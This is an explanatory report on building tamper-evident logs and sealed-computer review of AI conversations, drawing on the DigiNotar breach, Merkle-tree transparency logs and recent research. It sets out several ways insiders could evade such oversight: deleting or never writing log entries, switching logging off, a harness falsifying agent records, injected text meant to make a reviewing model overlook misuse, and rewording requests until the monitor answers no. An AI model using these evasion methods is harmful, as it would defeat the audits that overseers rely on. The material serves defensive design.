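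According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the breach, an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed the problem was over. On 28 August someone published a false google.com certificate that the company had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

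The intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers, and DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same machines. Somebody, presumably the intruder, switched off logging on one server for eight hours on 2 July. Another server's log has a six-and-a-half-hour gap that began less than two hours after the intruder issued 198 false certificates there.

DigiNotar's software signed blocks of each log file so that staff could check them for changes. When an employee ran the check, only two files failed, and one of those failures fits an occasion when staff shut down a server in a hurry. The log had two gaps, and the files on either side of each one passed. The signatures couldn't show what the server had done while logging was off.

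Fox-IT learned more by comparing records. Every certificate has a serial number, and the software kept a separate list of them. The investigators found 236 serial numbers with no matching certificate, some of them in recovered deleted files. The logs also mentioned 198 false certificates that were missing from the database, which may explain most of these numbers but leaves at least 38 unexplained. Those 38 or more could come from undiscovered false certificates or from software errors. The investigators couldn't tell which because the log hadn't recorded serial numbers. They concluded that the absence of suspicious entries didn't show that nothing had happened.

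### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. A tiny change to the text produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the latest entry and the hash before it:

*h_i* = *H*(*h_(i−1)*, *e_i*)

Here *e_i* is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and *h_0* is a fixed starting value. The table shows a three-entry log before and after Ben, an engineer, changes the second entry to "Ben asks how to sort a customer list". The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

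| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after Ben's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks for a sales summary | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2 | Ben asks how to copy the customer database | c07e | 91d3 |
| 3 | Ana asks for a translation | 2b68 | e5f0 |

If Ben changes only the text, a reviewer who recalculates the second hash will get 91d3, while the log still contains c07e. Ben can make the chain consistent again by also replacing the second and third hashes, but it will then end in e5f0 instead of 2b68. Only a reviewer who saved the original final hash will know that something has changed. A plain hash chain therefore protects a log only if someone keeps a recent hash where the insider cannot alter it.

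Another option is to mix a secret key into every hash, so that nobody without the key can recalculate the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this method on logs of ten entries. It tried five kinds of tampering 100 times each, including edits, deletions from the middle and swapped entries, and detected all 500 attempts. The test did not include removing the last entry or preventing an entry from being written. The method also fails if the attacker knows the key, and an insider who runs the logging system might know it.

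### Short proofs about very long logs

To check a hash chain from the beginning, a reviewer has to process every entry. That is awkward for a log of a billion conversations, especially if the reviewer isn't supposed to read most of them. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses a Merkle tree instead. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how to build one. The log operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries:

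- *a* = *H*(*e_1*), *b* = *H*(*e_2*), *c* = *H*(*e_3*), *d* = *H*(*e_4*)
- *g* = *H*(*a*, *b*), *h* = *H*(*c*, *d*)
- root *k* = *H*(*g*, *h*)

Suppose a reviewer has the third entry and the root, and wants to know whether the entry is in the log. The operator sends only *d* and *g*. The reviewer hashes the entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *h*, and combines *g* with *h*. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and the reviewer can check it without seeing any other entries.

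An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. A billion is slightly less than 2^30, so a proof for one of a billion entries contains about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is less than a kilobyte.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to a log, without changing the old ones. Suppose the operator adds three entries to the four above. The old root *k* becomes the left half of the new tree, and a hash *l* of the three new entries becomes the right half, so the new root is *H*(*k*, *l*). The operator sends *l* to a reviewer who saved *k*, and the reviewer checks that *H*(*k*, *l*) matches the new root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, it couldn't find a value of *l* that passed this check. For a billion entries, a consistency proof takes at most 31 hashes.

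Certificate authorities are expected to submit every new certificate to a public log, which returns a signed timestamp. Website owners can then watch the log for certificates they never requested. If DigiNotar had used such a log, Google might have spotted a false certificate soon after 10 July, seven weeks before one became public. If the intruder had kept the false certificates out of the log, browsers that required a timestamp would have rejected them.

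### Catching a log that has two versions

A dishonest provider could keep two logs, each with a valid tree, and show a user the one that contains her conversation and the reviewer the one that doesn't. Neither would notice unless they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but leave the solution to others.

The usual solution is to have independent witnesses sign the roots. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness keeps a record of the last root it signed for each log, and signs a new one only if the operator supplies a valid consistency proof from the old root. Once a log has split into two versions, an honest witness that has signed one will not sign the other, because no valid consistency proof connects them.

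Users and reviewers then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. According to *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification for these signatures, software can check this before it relies on an inclusion proof. If there are five witnesses and a root needs three signatures, two conflicting roots would need six, so at least one witness would have to sign both. With *n* witnesses and a threshold of *q* signatures, at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses would have to sign both roots. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 12, the operator would need to corrupt at least nine.

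This arithmetic assumes that everyone uses the same list of witnesses. If users trusted one group of witnesses and reviewers trusted a completely separate one, the operator could show each group a different version of the log.

Transparency.dev reports 15 deployed witness devices, held by custodians in a network that a single team operates. An AI provider could use such a network without showing any conversations to the witnesses, which check only hashes and signatures. For the same reason, witnesses can't detect false or missing entries.

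### Four attacks on a log

Ben has four main ways to hide what he asked the model:

| Attack | Do hashes saved outside the company expose it? | How Ben could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the entry | Yes, if a saved hash already covers it | Edit it before the next hash leaves the company |
| Delete the latest entries | Yes, if a saved hash already covers them | Delete them before the next hash leaves |
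| Never write the entry | No | Nothing more is needed |
| Switch logging off | No, although the gap may be visible | Switch it off only for his own account or server |

People sometimes overlook the second attack. If Ben removes the last ten entries from a hash chain, the remaining chain is still valid. Only someone who has seen a later hash or knows how long the log should be can tell that entries are missing.

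How often hashes leave the company matters for the same reason. If a provider handled a billion conversations a day and sent out a root every ten minutes, insiders could edit or delete up to about 7 million recent conversations at any moment. Sending a root every second would reduce that to about 12,000.

To expose a complete shutdown of logging, the system could write a "heartbeat" entry every few seconds, even when nobody is using the model. The reviewer could tell from a missing heartbeat when logging had stopped, but not what people did during the gap. If Ben switched off logging only for himself, the heartbeats would continue, and the case would be the same as if he had never written the entry.

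The hardest problem is entries that were never written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signing the log cannot solve it. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its AI agent sent. In one case, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third, unapproved email and doesn't log it. The log, including its hashes and signatures, is identical in both cases. A reviewer who has only this log must reach the same verdict in both, so a reviewer who certifies the claim will be wrong in the second case.

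The proof assumes that the company may leave entries out but never invents them, and that any outside record is accurate. Under those assumptions, the argument is hard to dispute. It also shows that disproving the company's claim takes different evidence from confirming it. If the record of approvals is complete, a single unapproved email in an outside mail server's record can disprove the claim. To confirm it, the reviewer needs a record that would have revealed every unapproved email.

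*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a real coding agent. An agent runs inside a "harness", software that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the record of what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness's record and made the harness falsify the record in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in half of them and added a made-up sentence in the other half. The hash chain passed its check every time, because the record was false when it was written and had not been changed since.

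Entries can also go missing by accident. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections, and nothing in the finished records showed that anything was missing.

### Finding use that nobody logged

Certificate Transparency's defense against unlogged certificates doesn't carry over well to AI. To use a false certificate, an attacker has to present it to the victim's browser, which can refuse any certificate that isn't in a log. But someone misusing an AI model can use its answer as soon as he reads it, and he has no reason to refuse an unlogged one.

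AI providers therefore need other ways to find missing entries. Four of them are worth combining, but each has limits:

| Check | How it works | How collusion defeats it | What an unlogged copy of the model does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts | The provider gives the user a receipt for each exchange, and the user can demand an inclusion proof | The user agrees not to ask | Issues no receipts |
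| Sequence numbers | Each request gets the next number, so a missing entry leaves a gap | The person who runs the counter skips the request | Never uses the counter |
| A single gateway | All requests pass through one system, which logs each before the model sees it | The gateway's administrator adds a bypass | Needs no gateway |
| Matching other records | The reviewer compares the log with bills and hardware use | Someone adjusts both records | Leaves no bill; hardware use shows it only on metered machines |

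Receipts work well for honest customers. If a provider deleted a journalist's conversation, she could produce the signed receipt and show that the provider had broken its promise to log it. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that with newer public logs, the user's software checks an inclusion proof instead of accepting a signed timestamp. The user then has evidence that the entry is in the log, not just a promise to add it. But receipts don't help when the user wants the conversation deleted.

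**Sequence numbers** are most useful when the system assigns them before it does the work and keeps them apart from the log. For example, an intruder deleted certificates from DigiNotar's database, but investigators recovered many of the serial numbers and could see that certificates were missing.

**A single gateway** is the most important of the four because it prevents omissions instead of detecting them later. The gateway should refuse a request when it can't write to the log, or an insider could get unlogged answers by breaking the log. The drawback is that a fault in the logging system would also interrupt the service. Engineers who maintain the model's servers may also be able to send requests directly to the model. Zhao notes that reviewers need some assurance that nothing can bypass the gateway, which the gateway's own record can't provide. Hardware that can prove which program it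 is running may help.

**Matching the log against another record** has the best experimental support. Dai and colleagues recorded the messages between the harness and the model in a second ledger outside the harness. They then compared the harness's record with the ledger to find omitted messages, which appeared only in the ledger, and invented ones, which appeared only in the harness's record. In a test whose rules they fixed beforehand, the comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

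Reading the record carefully was much less effective. In an earlier set of runs, the AI reader that best distinguished altered records from unaltered ones detected 49 per cent of the alterations, and a panel of people detected 37 per cent. Another AI reader detected 85 per cent, but it also wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered records.

The researchers ran the second ledger themselves, and nobody was trying to corrupt it. An insider who controlled both records could change them to match. Customers' own records, which the provider's staff don't control, could serve as the second ledger instead. Each request would need an identification number in both records, or the reviewer would have the same difficulty as DigiNotar's investigators.

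A provider's own staff are harder to check this way, because their use may involve no customer or bill. The reviewer could instead compare the number of tokens in the log with the work the hardware has done. This calculation is imprecise, since the work per token varies with the model and the length of the conversation. Suppose a provider generates 10 trillion tokens a day and the comparison is accurate to 1 per cent. An insider could then hide 100 billion tokens a day, when planning a theft might take only a million.

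Hardware figures are therefore more useful for finding large projects, such as a secret team of thousands of AI researchers. But the provider's figures won't show even a large project if it runs on a copy of the model's weights outside the company, so a complete logging system also depends on preventing anyone from copying the weights out.

### Dividing control and copying the log elsewhere

Most of these checks fail if one person controls both the log and the record used to check it. Separation of duties guards against this by giving different people control of the model's servers, the log, the signing keys and the hardware meters. Ben would then have to persuade a colleague to help, and the colleague might report him.

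DigiNotar had a control of this kind but seems to have undermined it by leaving signing keys active, so that an intruder didn't need a second person's approval. An intruder who took over a certificate server could issue certificates only if someone had activated its signing key with a smartcard. On several servers, the software had been producing signed lists automatically, which required an active key, so the intruder could use those keys. DigiNotar said that the smartcard for another server stayed in a vault throughout the break-in, and that server's log contains no activity from that period.

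Separation of duties is also weaker against a chief executive, who may be able to give orders to everyone involved, so at least one of those people should work for another organisation.

That organisation could act as a custodian and receive a copy of each log entry within seconds. Ben could still delete the provider's copy, but to hide the deletion he would also have to break into the custodian's systems before anyone compared the two copies. If DigiNotar had sent its logs elsewhere, the investigators would have had entries that the intruder couldn't alter afterwards. They would still have lacked entries for the hours when logging was off.

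The custodian could hold either hashes alone or the encrypted full text. A billion 32-byte hashes a day would take up 32 gigabytes, which is easy to send and store. The custodian could use them to detect that an entry had changed or disappeared, but not to recover the original. Full copies would preserve the evidence but need more bandwidth and storage. At Google's rate of about 46 trillion tokens a day, and again assuming four bytes per token, the provider would have to send roughly 2 gigabytes every second, which a large data centre could probably manage.

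To reduce the risk of theft, the provider can encrypt each entry before sending it and give the key to someone other than the custodian. The reviewer would then need the copy from one organisation and the key from another, and no organisation outside the company could read the log alone.

### What researchers have built for AI

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fuller design and a small, working Python library. The design addresses a slightly different problem from misuse, such as when a bank's chatbot gives a customer bad mortgage advice and the bank needs to find out which version was running and who approved it.

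The library has three main parts. The first attaches to common AI software and records events such as a training run or a request to a deployed model. The second lets staff record decisions, including who approved a model and why. Both write to a single hash-chained file. The third recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

For each request to a deployed model, the library stores hashes of the request and response, the time the model took and, optionally, a short preview of the text. This protects privacy, but a reviewer looking for misuse would need to get the full conversation from somewhere else. The reviewer could then use the hashes to check that nobody had changed it.

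Ojewale and colleagues say that the library takes little effort to add and has modest overhead, but they report no measurements of its speed and no attempt to attack the log. They also say that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has cut entries from the log, but this works only for entries in the middle. To detect missing entries at the end, the auditor needs a later hash from another source. Their wider design would allow this by sending hashes to an outside service. The library also cannot detect when an engineer trains or runs a model without attaching the library.

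Other designs focus more on outside verification. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the details of an AI agent's actions, records hashes on a blockchain and can reveal one event without revealing the rest. The design explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the system can protect only the events that reach it.

Public logs of this kind are well established for certificates and software. Transparency.dev's list includes logs for Android, firmware and packages in the Go programming language. For AI, *Right to History* (February 2026) claimed that nobody had yet applied the method to an agent's actions at the operating-system level, and proposed a system to do so. That system is a research design, so it provides little evidence of how such a log would perform at a company with a billion conversations a day and insiders who wanted to defeat it.

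### Publishing hashes and deleting conversations

A provider can publish the root of its log without publishing any conversations, because nobody can work backwards from the root to the text. But a published root usually comes with the number of log entries, so competitors could see how busy the service was.

The hashes of individual entries need more care because inclusion proofs reveal some of them. If a prompt is short or predictable, someone could identify it by hashing thousands of likely prompts and looking for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping the number secret, so that guessing the prompt is not enough to reproduce the hash.

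Deletion looks like a bigger obstacle, since users may have a legal right to have their data erased and the purpose of the log is to stop anyone from erasing things. But the log can separate the proof from the text. Instead of putting the conversation itself into the chain, the provider puts in a hash of it:

*h_i* = *H*(*h_(i−1)*, *H*(*r_i*, *t_i*))

Here *t_i* is the text of the conversation and *r_i* is its random number. To delete the conversation, the provider erases both but keeps the inner hash. Anyone can still check the rest of the chain, but nobody can recover the text or test a guess about it. The same method works with a Merkle tree. If a custodian holds an encrypted copy, the organisation with the key for that entry can make the copy unreadable by destroying the key.

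This may not satisfy every privacy regulator. The account name and the time of the conversation can also identify someone, so they would need to go into the erasable part. Whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data may depend on what other records the provider has kept.

An insider could also misuse the deletion procedure. If Ben can request the erasure of his own conversations, he doesn't need to attack the hash chain. The provider should record each deletion as a new entry, with the reason and the names of the people who approved it. It should also require approval from someone outside the company before erasing a conversation early. A reviewer could then see that Ben had requested 40 deletions the day before an investigation, even though the conversations were gone.

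## Reviewing encrypted logs inside a sealed computer

Hashes and outside copies can show that nobody has altered a log, but they don't determine who should read it. Banks objected to Anthropic's reviewers, and OpenAI objected to the Times's lawyers. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a prototype in which an open-weight language model reads the logs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). No person can decrypt the logs, and only answers that both sides have agreed on in advance can leave the machine.

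### What the hardware can prove

The operator of an ordinary cloud server can read everything its customers' programs hold in memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version of a TEE prevents this. A small security processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each customer's virtual machine and never reveals it to the operator. The chip encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so the operator sees only encrypted data. The hardware also detects attempts to swap pages of memory or replay old ones.

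Attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running inside:

1. When the machine starts, the security processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded. This hash is the "measurement".
2. The person checking sends a fresh random number, so that the operator can't answer with an old report.
3. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. Its signing key derives from secrets fused into the chip at the factory.
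4. The person checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with that of the program they expected.

If anyone changes the program before it starts, the measurement changes and the check fails. But attestation only identifies a program. Software that secretly copied every log to a competitor would also have a valid measurement, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program the chip measured.

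The measurement can also miss settings that change what a program does, because they aren't part of what the chip hashes, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The security firm Trail of Bits strongly emphasized this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. An attacker who takes over the operating system inside the TEE could also change files after the measurement.

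Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory is outside the main chip's protection. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own attestation, which the TEE can check and attach to its report. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for AI services that use TEEs to keep users' messages hidden from the company running the service. Auditor in a box uses the same kind of hardware to let someone ask questions about the messages.

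### From a signed plan to an answer

A program that looks for conversations in which an AI helps with bioweapons can also look for political opinions if someone changes its instructions, which the customer can't see. The prototype's developers want to require the customer's signature for any such change.

In their example, an AI company called OpenBrain wants to know what share of a user's chats concern work. If the user is Alice, the full protocol would go as follows:

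1. Alice and OpenBrain sign a plan. It lists the inputs, each step of the computation and the outputs. A step is either a short program, which both sides approve word for word, or a prompt to a named open-weight model.
2. The box generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. The private key stays sealed to that program on that chip, so a modified program can't recover it.
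3. OpenBrain encrypts each of Alice's chats with the public key and stores only the encrypted version, which it can't read.
4. OpenBrain submits its question. The box checks the question against the plan and rejects it without running it if it is out of scope.
5. The box decrypts the chats, and the model labels each one "work" or "personal".
6. A filter searches the result for personal details and withholds any group of fewer than three chats. OpenBrain receives only the totals.

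The demo simplifies this by having the user upload her own chats. Even in the full version, the encryption protects Alice's chats only after OpenBrain has stored them. OpenBrain's model must process the text to answer her, so a dishonest company could keep a readable copy.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a workshop paper on the protocol, says the box never evaluates out-of-scope queries, but this is true only if the scope check catches them. In the example plan, that check compares OpenBrain's prompt with a written policy. If a language model makes the comparison, a carefully worded prompt might get past it.

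The minimum group size also protects Alice less than it seems to, because OpenBrain can compare answers over time. Suppose she has 40 chats, and OpenBrain learns that 29 are about work and 11 are personal. If she writes one more chat overnight and OpenBrain's next query returns 30 and 11, it knows the new chat was about work, even though every group in both answers met the minimum of three. A careless filter could leak even more directly. If it withheld a group of two but released the other 38, anyone who knew the total could subtract to find the size of the withheld group.

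Alice can read a plan before she signs it, and a bank could have its lawyers negotiate one. Hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users couldn't each review or negotiate a plan, so somebody would have to sign for them. The protocol allows someone other than the provider to ask the questions. The developers suggest that an outside evaluator could study a company's systems, decide which questions matter and set up the sealed computer to answer them regularly.

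### What one bit can reveal

A misuse reviewer might ask whether anyone had used a bank's key in the past 30 days to plan a break-in at another company. The review plan could permit only "yes" or "no" as the answer, and an ordinary program would enforce this at the last step by releasing only a 0 or a 1. Even if the model malfunctioned and output a client's file, that program could release only one bit per run. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also releases very little, but it sends OpenAI a category and a severity rather than a yes or no.

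However, the limit restricts how much information is revealed, not how sensitive it is. The question "Has this employee asked about cancer treatment?" also has a one-bit answer, so only the scope check can stop it.

Repeated questions add up. If each of *n* questions has *a* possible answers, together they can reveal at most

*n* × log₂ *a* bits.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a similar system for checking private code. Its AI auditor can answer each question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits of information. The table shows the minimum number of questions needed to pick out one possibility from many.

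| What someone wants to identify | Questions with two possible answers | Questions with four possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation in 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| One account in a million | 20 | 10 |
| One person on Earth | 33 | 17 |
| A secret 256-bit key | 256 | 128 |

Rowstron suggests a limit of about 40 questions per session, or 80 bits. That is too little to extract a 256-bit key, as he argues, but it is more than twice what it would take to single out one person on Earth, and a new session would bring another 80 bits. A plan should therefore limit the total across all sessions. The auditor in a box proposal mentions one bit a week, or 52 bits a year, as a possible rate for a recurring audit.

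A misuse reviewer may need to identify someone. If the computer answers "yes" when asked whether anyone was planning an attack, the reviewer could ask whether that person's account is in the first half of the accounts, then keep halving the group to find one account among a million in 20 questions. If the plan forbade this, the reviewer would know that somebody was planning an attack but not who. It would be more honest to specify in advance when the computer may release an account number and to whom.

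The time the box takes to answer can also reveal information, for example if it takes longer when it finds suspicious material. Rowstron proposes making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but hasn't built this.

### Appealing against a false flag

When the box flags someone by mistake, no person can open the conversation to see what went wrong. The developers instead give the flagged party a limited time to appeal inside the box, in one of two ways:

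- The party can submit a minimal correction to the data and have the box run the check again. If the model misread a misspelled word, correcting the spelling should remove the flag.
- The party can ask a second question that explains the first result. For instance, it might show that what looked like the name of a public figure was an internal name for a product.

The box judges both kinds of evidence using prompts the two sides have signed. It also records every appeal, including failed ones, in a public ledger, which will show if someone keeps trying small changes until one works.

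The developers argue that a flagged party has evidence that clears it if, and only if, the flag is false. They conclude that such evidence can settle "basically any dispute", and that it is acceptable for the classifier to raise more false alarms in order to miss less misuse.

The premise works well for a bank whose security team was testing its own defences. The team should have written authorisation, and the box could check that it covers the dates and computers in the conversation. The premise works badly for a novelist who asked how a character might poison her husband. The novelist is innocent because she doesn't intend to poison anyone, and nobody keeps a record of that. She could submit a draft chapter if she has one, but it would be weak evidence because a murderer could write one too.

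Evidence may also exist that the flagged party can't get or disclose. A freelance programmer may not know why his client wanted a tool, and a lawyer may be unable to reveal what a client told her. If someone steals a company's key and misuses it, the flag is correct even though the company is innocent.

Guilty people can have exonerating evidence too. A spyware company could write itself an authorisation letter before it started work. The correction route is risky for the same reason. If deleting a phrase removes the flag, the phrase caused the flag, but the flag may still have been right. The box would have to determine whether the corrected version is the true one, often with only the flagged party's word as evidence.

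A more sensitive classifier would also create a lot of work. In the earlier worked example, ten times as many false alarms from the first classifier left about 100,000 false flags a day, so up to that many innocent people or companies might have to prove their innocence to a machine each day, and some would miss the deadline. A fair process would need a person to hear the hard cases, and that person would have to read the conversations.

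Appeals can also leak information. When one succeeds, the model writes a few words for the public ledger to summarize the correction, such as "Corrected a misspelled name". Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits, so a compromised model could leak far more through the summary than through its yes-or-no answer. It would be safer to have the model choose from fixed categories of correction.

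A reader's comment on *Auditor-in-a-Box* describes another leak. Someone could rig the model to raise a false alarm whenever it detected that a rival was using a certain training method. The rival would win its appeal, but the alarm would already have revealed that it used the method. The reader suggests using five models from five different companies and requiring a majority vote before any output leaves the computer, so that at least three companies would have to collude.

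### Chips, tricks and weak models

The sealed computer is only as secure as its hardware. Asad and colleagues list side channels among the attacks that AMD's design doesn't promise to stop. These are indirect clues, such as timing, that may let someone who controls the machine infer what is happening inside. The design also assumes that anyone with physical possession of the machine won't tamper with the chip or its memory.

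That assumption is a problem when the provider under review owns the data centre. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that a cheap physical attack had defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. AMD's current firmware checks for one class of physical attack when a machine starts, but the design still doesn't cover physical attacks in general. Keeping the computer in a building that the provider doesn't control would help.

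Reviewers must also trust the chipmaker. Gloria Z notes that anyone with access to a manufacturer's keys could in principle produce valid attestations for a machine that doesn't exist. That risk may be acceptable in a dispute between a bank and Anthropic, but it is less acceptable if the suspect is a government that could pressure the manufacturer.

A user can also attack the reviewing model by including text in a conversation that is meant to make the model overlook the rest. Because the model's weights are public, the user can test such text on an identical copy until it works. The developers suggest choosing at random among several models for each run and letting each side add a secret filter that looks for such text.

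Rowstron accepts that his system can't reliably block misleading text. It relies on deterrence instead, since the text stays in a signed record that could later be used in court. This might deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it would do less to deter an anonymous user with a stolen key. Nobody is likely to examine the record, also, once the sealed computer has returned "no".

A misuser may not need to manipulate the model. If he can read the plan, he knows the exact question and can reword his requests until a copy of the model answers "no". The customer's right to approve the question is the design's main attraction, but it also helps a dishonest customer evade the review. Secret filters don't solve this if they look only for attempts to manipulate the model. The one-bit limit would still protect everyone's privacy after a successful evasion, but the review would miss the misuse.

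The model may also be too weak to answer the question. Rowstron's auditor can run a small model inside the TEE or send material to a stronger one elsewhere, which exposes some of the private data to that model's provider. He used a stronger external model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to audit the code for 21 published computer science papers. When he deliberately paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system correctly answered every time that the code did not implement the paper. But 18 answers to three more subjective questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, differed from the first run, although the code was the same.

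Judging misuse is often more like answering the subjective questions. The test also used an emulated TEE, and each audit took between about 20 and 85 minutes, so it provides little evidence about reviewing a billion short chats with a small model. Even a very capable model can't answer some questions from the log alone, such as whether a bank authorised a security test when the authorisation is in an email that the sealed computer never receives.

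Attestation can't show that the box received every conversation. Gloria Z explains that an operator could start a second, unmonitored virtual machine on the same hardware, and the attested one couldn't detect it. The reviewer would need separate checks for completeness, such as the network taps and signed hashes that *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes. With auditor in a box, an outside evaluator would return periodically to check that the company was still sending its data to the box.

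The prototype runs its example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, which shows that the protocol can be built with existing hardware. But it isn't ready for private conversations. The developers say that data and plans in the demo "are not actually secure", because anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. They add that nobody has tested the prototype by trying to break its security guarantees.

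### Adding noise to protect everyone

Adding random noise to the totals is a well-known remedy for the overnight trick that exposed Alice's new chat. If the box had reported 31 work chats one day and 28 the next, OpenBrain couldn't have told what the new chat was about. Differential privacy defines mathematically how much protection the noise gives.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to summaries of chatbot use. Take two sets of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*,

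Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

The same must hold with *x* and *x′* exchanged. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so any result is almost equally likely whether or not a given conversation is in the data. The term δ allows a small departure from this rule. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including Alice's conversation could make a result at most about 11 per cent more likely.

Anthropic's Clio offers no such guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues said that one would be difficult to apply to Clio's detailed written summaries, and they relied on several layers of practical protection instead. *CLIOPATRA* later reported that an attacker could still extract private information from a system of this kind.

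Urania keeps Clio's basic idea but changes what reaches the final summary:

1. It groups similar conversations, as Clio does, but adds noise when it works out the centres of the groups.
2. It adds noise to each group's size and skips any group that appears too small.
3. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and chooses up to five keywords for each, from a fixed list.
4. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
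5. A model writes the summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversations.

The noise can make an empty group look large enough to keep, and Urania then gives it random keywords. Each noisy step weakens the privacy protection, and the total ε is the sum of the values for clustering, group sizes and keywords. Repeating a query adds to ε, because someone could average many noisy answers to recover the true one. A reviewer therefore needs a limit on total ε over time, much as the box needs a limit on the bits it outputs.

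The guarantee holds whatever the language models do, whereas Clio's protections depend on its models following instructions. Liu and colleagues report that Urania was more robust than a simplified copy of Clio in a basic privacy test they designed. (They had to make the copy because Anthropic hasn't published Clio's code.)

A differentially private system, which hides whether any one conversation is in the data, must also hide whether one dangerous conversation is there. Suppose such a system raises an alarm on 1 per cent of days when the log contains no misuse. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, adding one conversation about a planned attack can raise the chance of an alarm to at most 0.01 × e, or 2.7 per cent. The system would therefore miss the conversation at least 97 per cent of the time, however good its model was. Detecting it 90 per cent of the time at the same false-alarm rate would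 require an ε of at least ln 90, or about 4.5. At that level, any innocent person's conversation could also make some results 90 times as likely.

A better classifier can't remove this conflict, because differential privacy protects the attacker's conversation exactly as it protects Alice's. The yes-or-no answer from auditor in a box is useful for finding one misuser only because it isn't differentially private. Changing a single conversation can change the answer completely.

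Larger campaigns are easier to detect because Urania's definition of privacy protects single conversations, and the protection weakens for someone who has many. With an ε of 0.1 per conversation, 50 conversations together have an ε of 5, which would allow an alarm to be up to 148 times as likely with them as without them. But Urania might skip a group of 50 as too small. If it kept the group, the reviewer would receive a summary of a suspicious topic but couldn't trace the accounts behind it.

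## A complete record in another field: the US stock market's audit trail

Finance already has a compulsory log that covers every user and goes to outside reviewers. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records orders and trades in US stocks and options across all brokers and exchanges, and regulators search it for fraud and manipulation.

### Why the older records weren't enough

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share indices temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, couldn't fully reconstruct which orders had been waiting on the exchanges that day.

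Regulators had several partial records. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the oldest, known as "blue sheets", which brokers supply on request. They list only completed trades, so they leave out cancelled orders.

A later system, which belonged to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), did record orders. FINRA is a non-governmental body that oversees more than 3,200 brokerages. But FINRA (2026) explains in a letter to the SEC that this system received no order or trade data from the exchanges and no options data. Staff had to get each exchange's records separately and convert them to a common format. They couldn't always match two sets accurately, because the sets might share no detailed field.

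In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and in July 2024 they told the SEC that the system was complete, twelve years after the rule. On the same timetable, an AI log ordered today would be complete in 2038. It might be quicker to build, because a few providers handle much of the AI traffic, whereas the CAT required many brokers and over 20 exchanges to report in compatible ways.

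### How the CAT follows an order

Firms report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order. Each record gives the time, the security, the firm and the order's terms, such as price and size.

Suppose Carla asks her broker, Alder, to buy 500 shares. Alder passes the order to a larger broker, Birch, which sends it to an exchange. The table shows the records in simplified form, with invented numbers.

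| Firm | Event | Firm's own number for the order | Number shared with the other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Receives Carla's order | A17 | |
| Alder | Sends it to Birch | A17 | R1 |
| Birch | Receives it from Alder | B52 | R1 |
| Birch | Sends it to the exchange | B52 | R2 |
| Exchange | Receives it from Birch | X09 | R2 |
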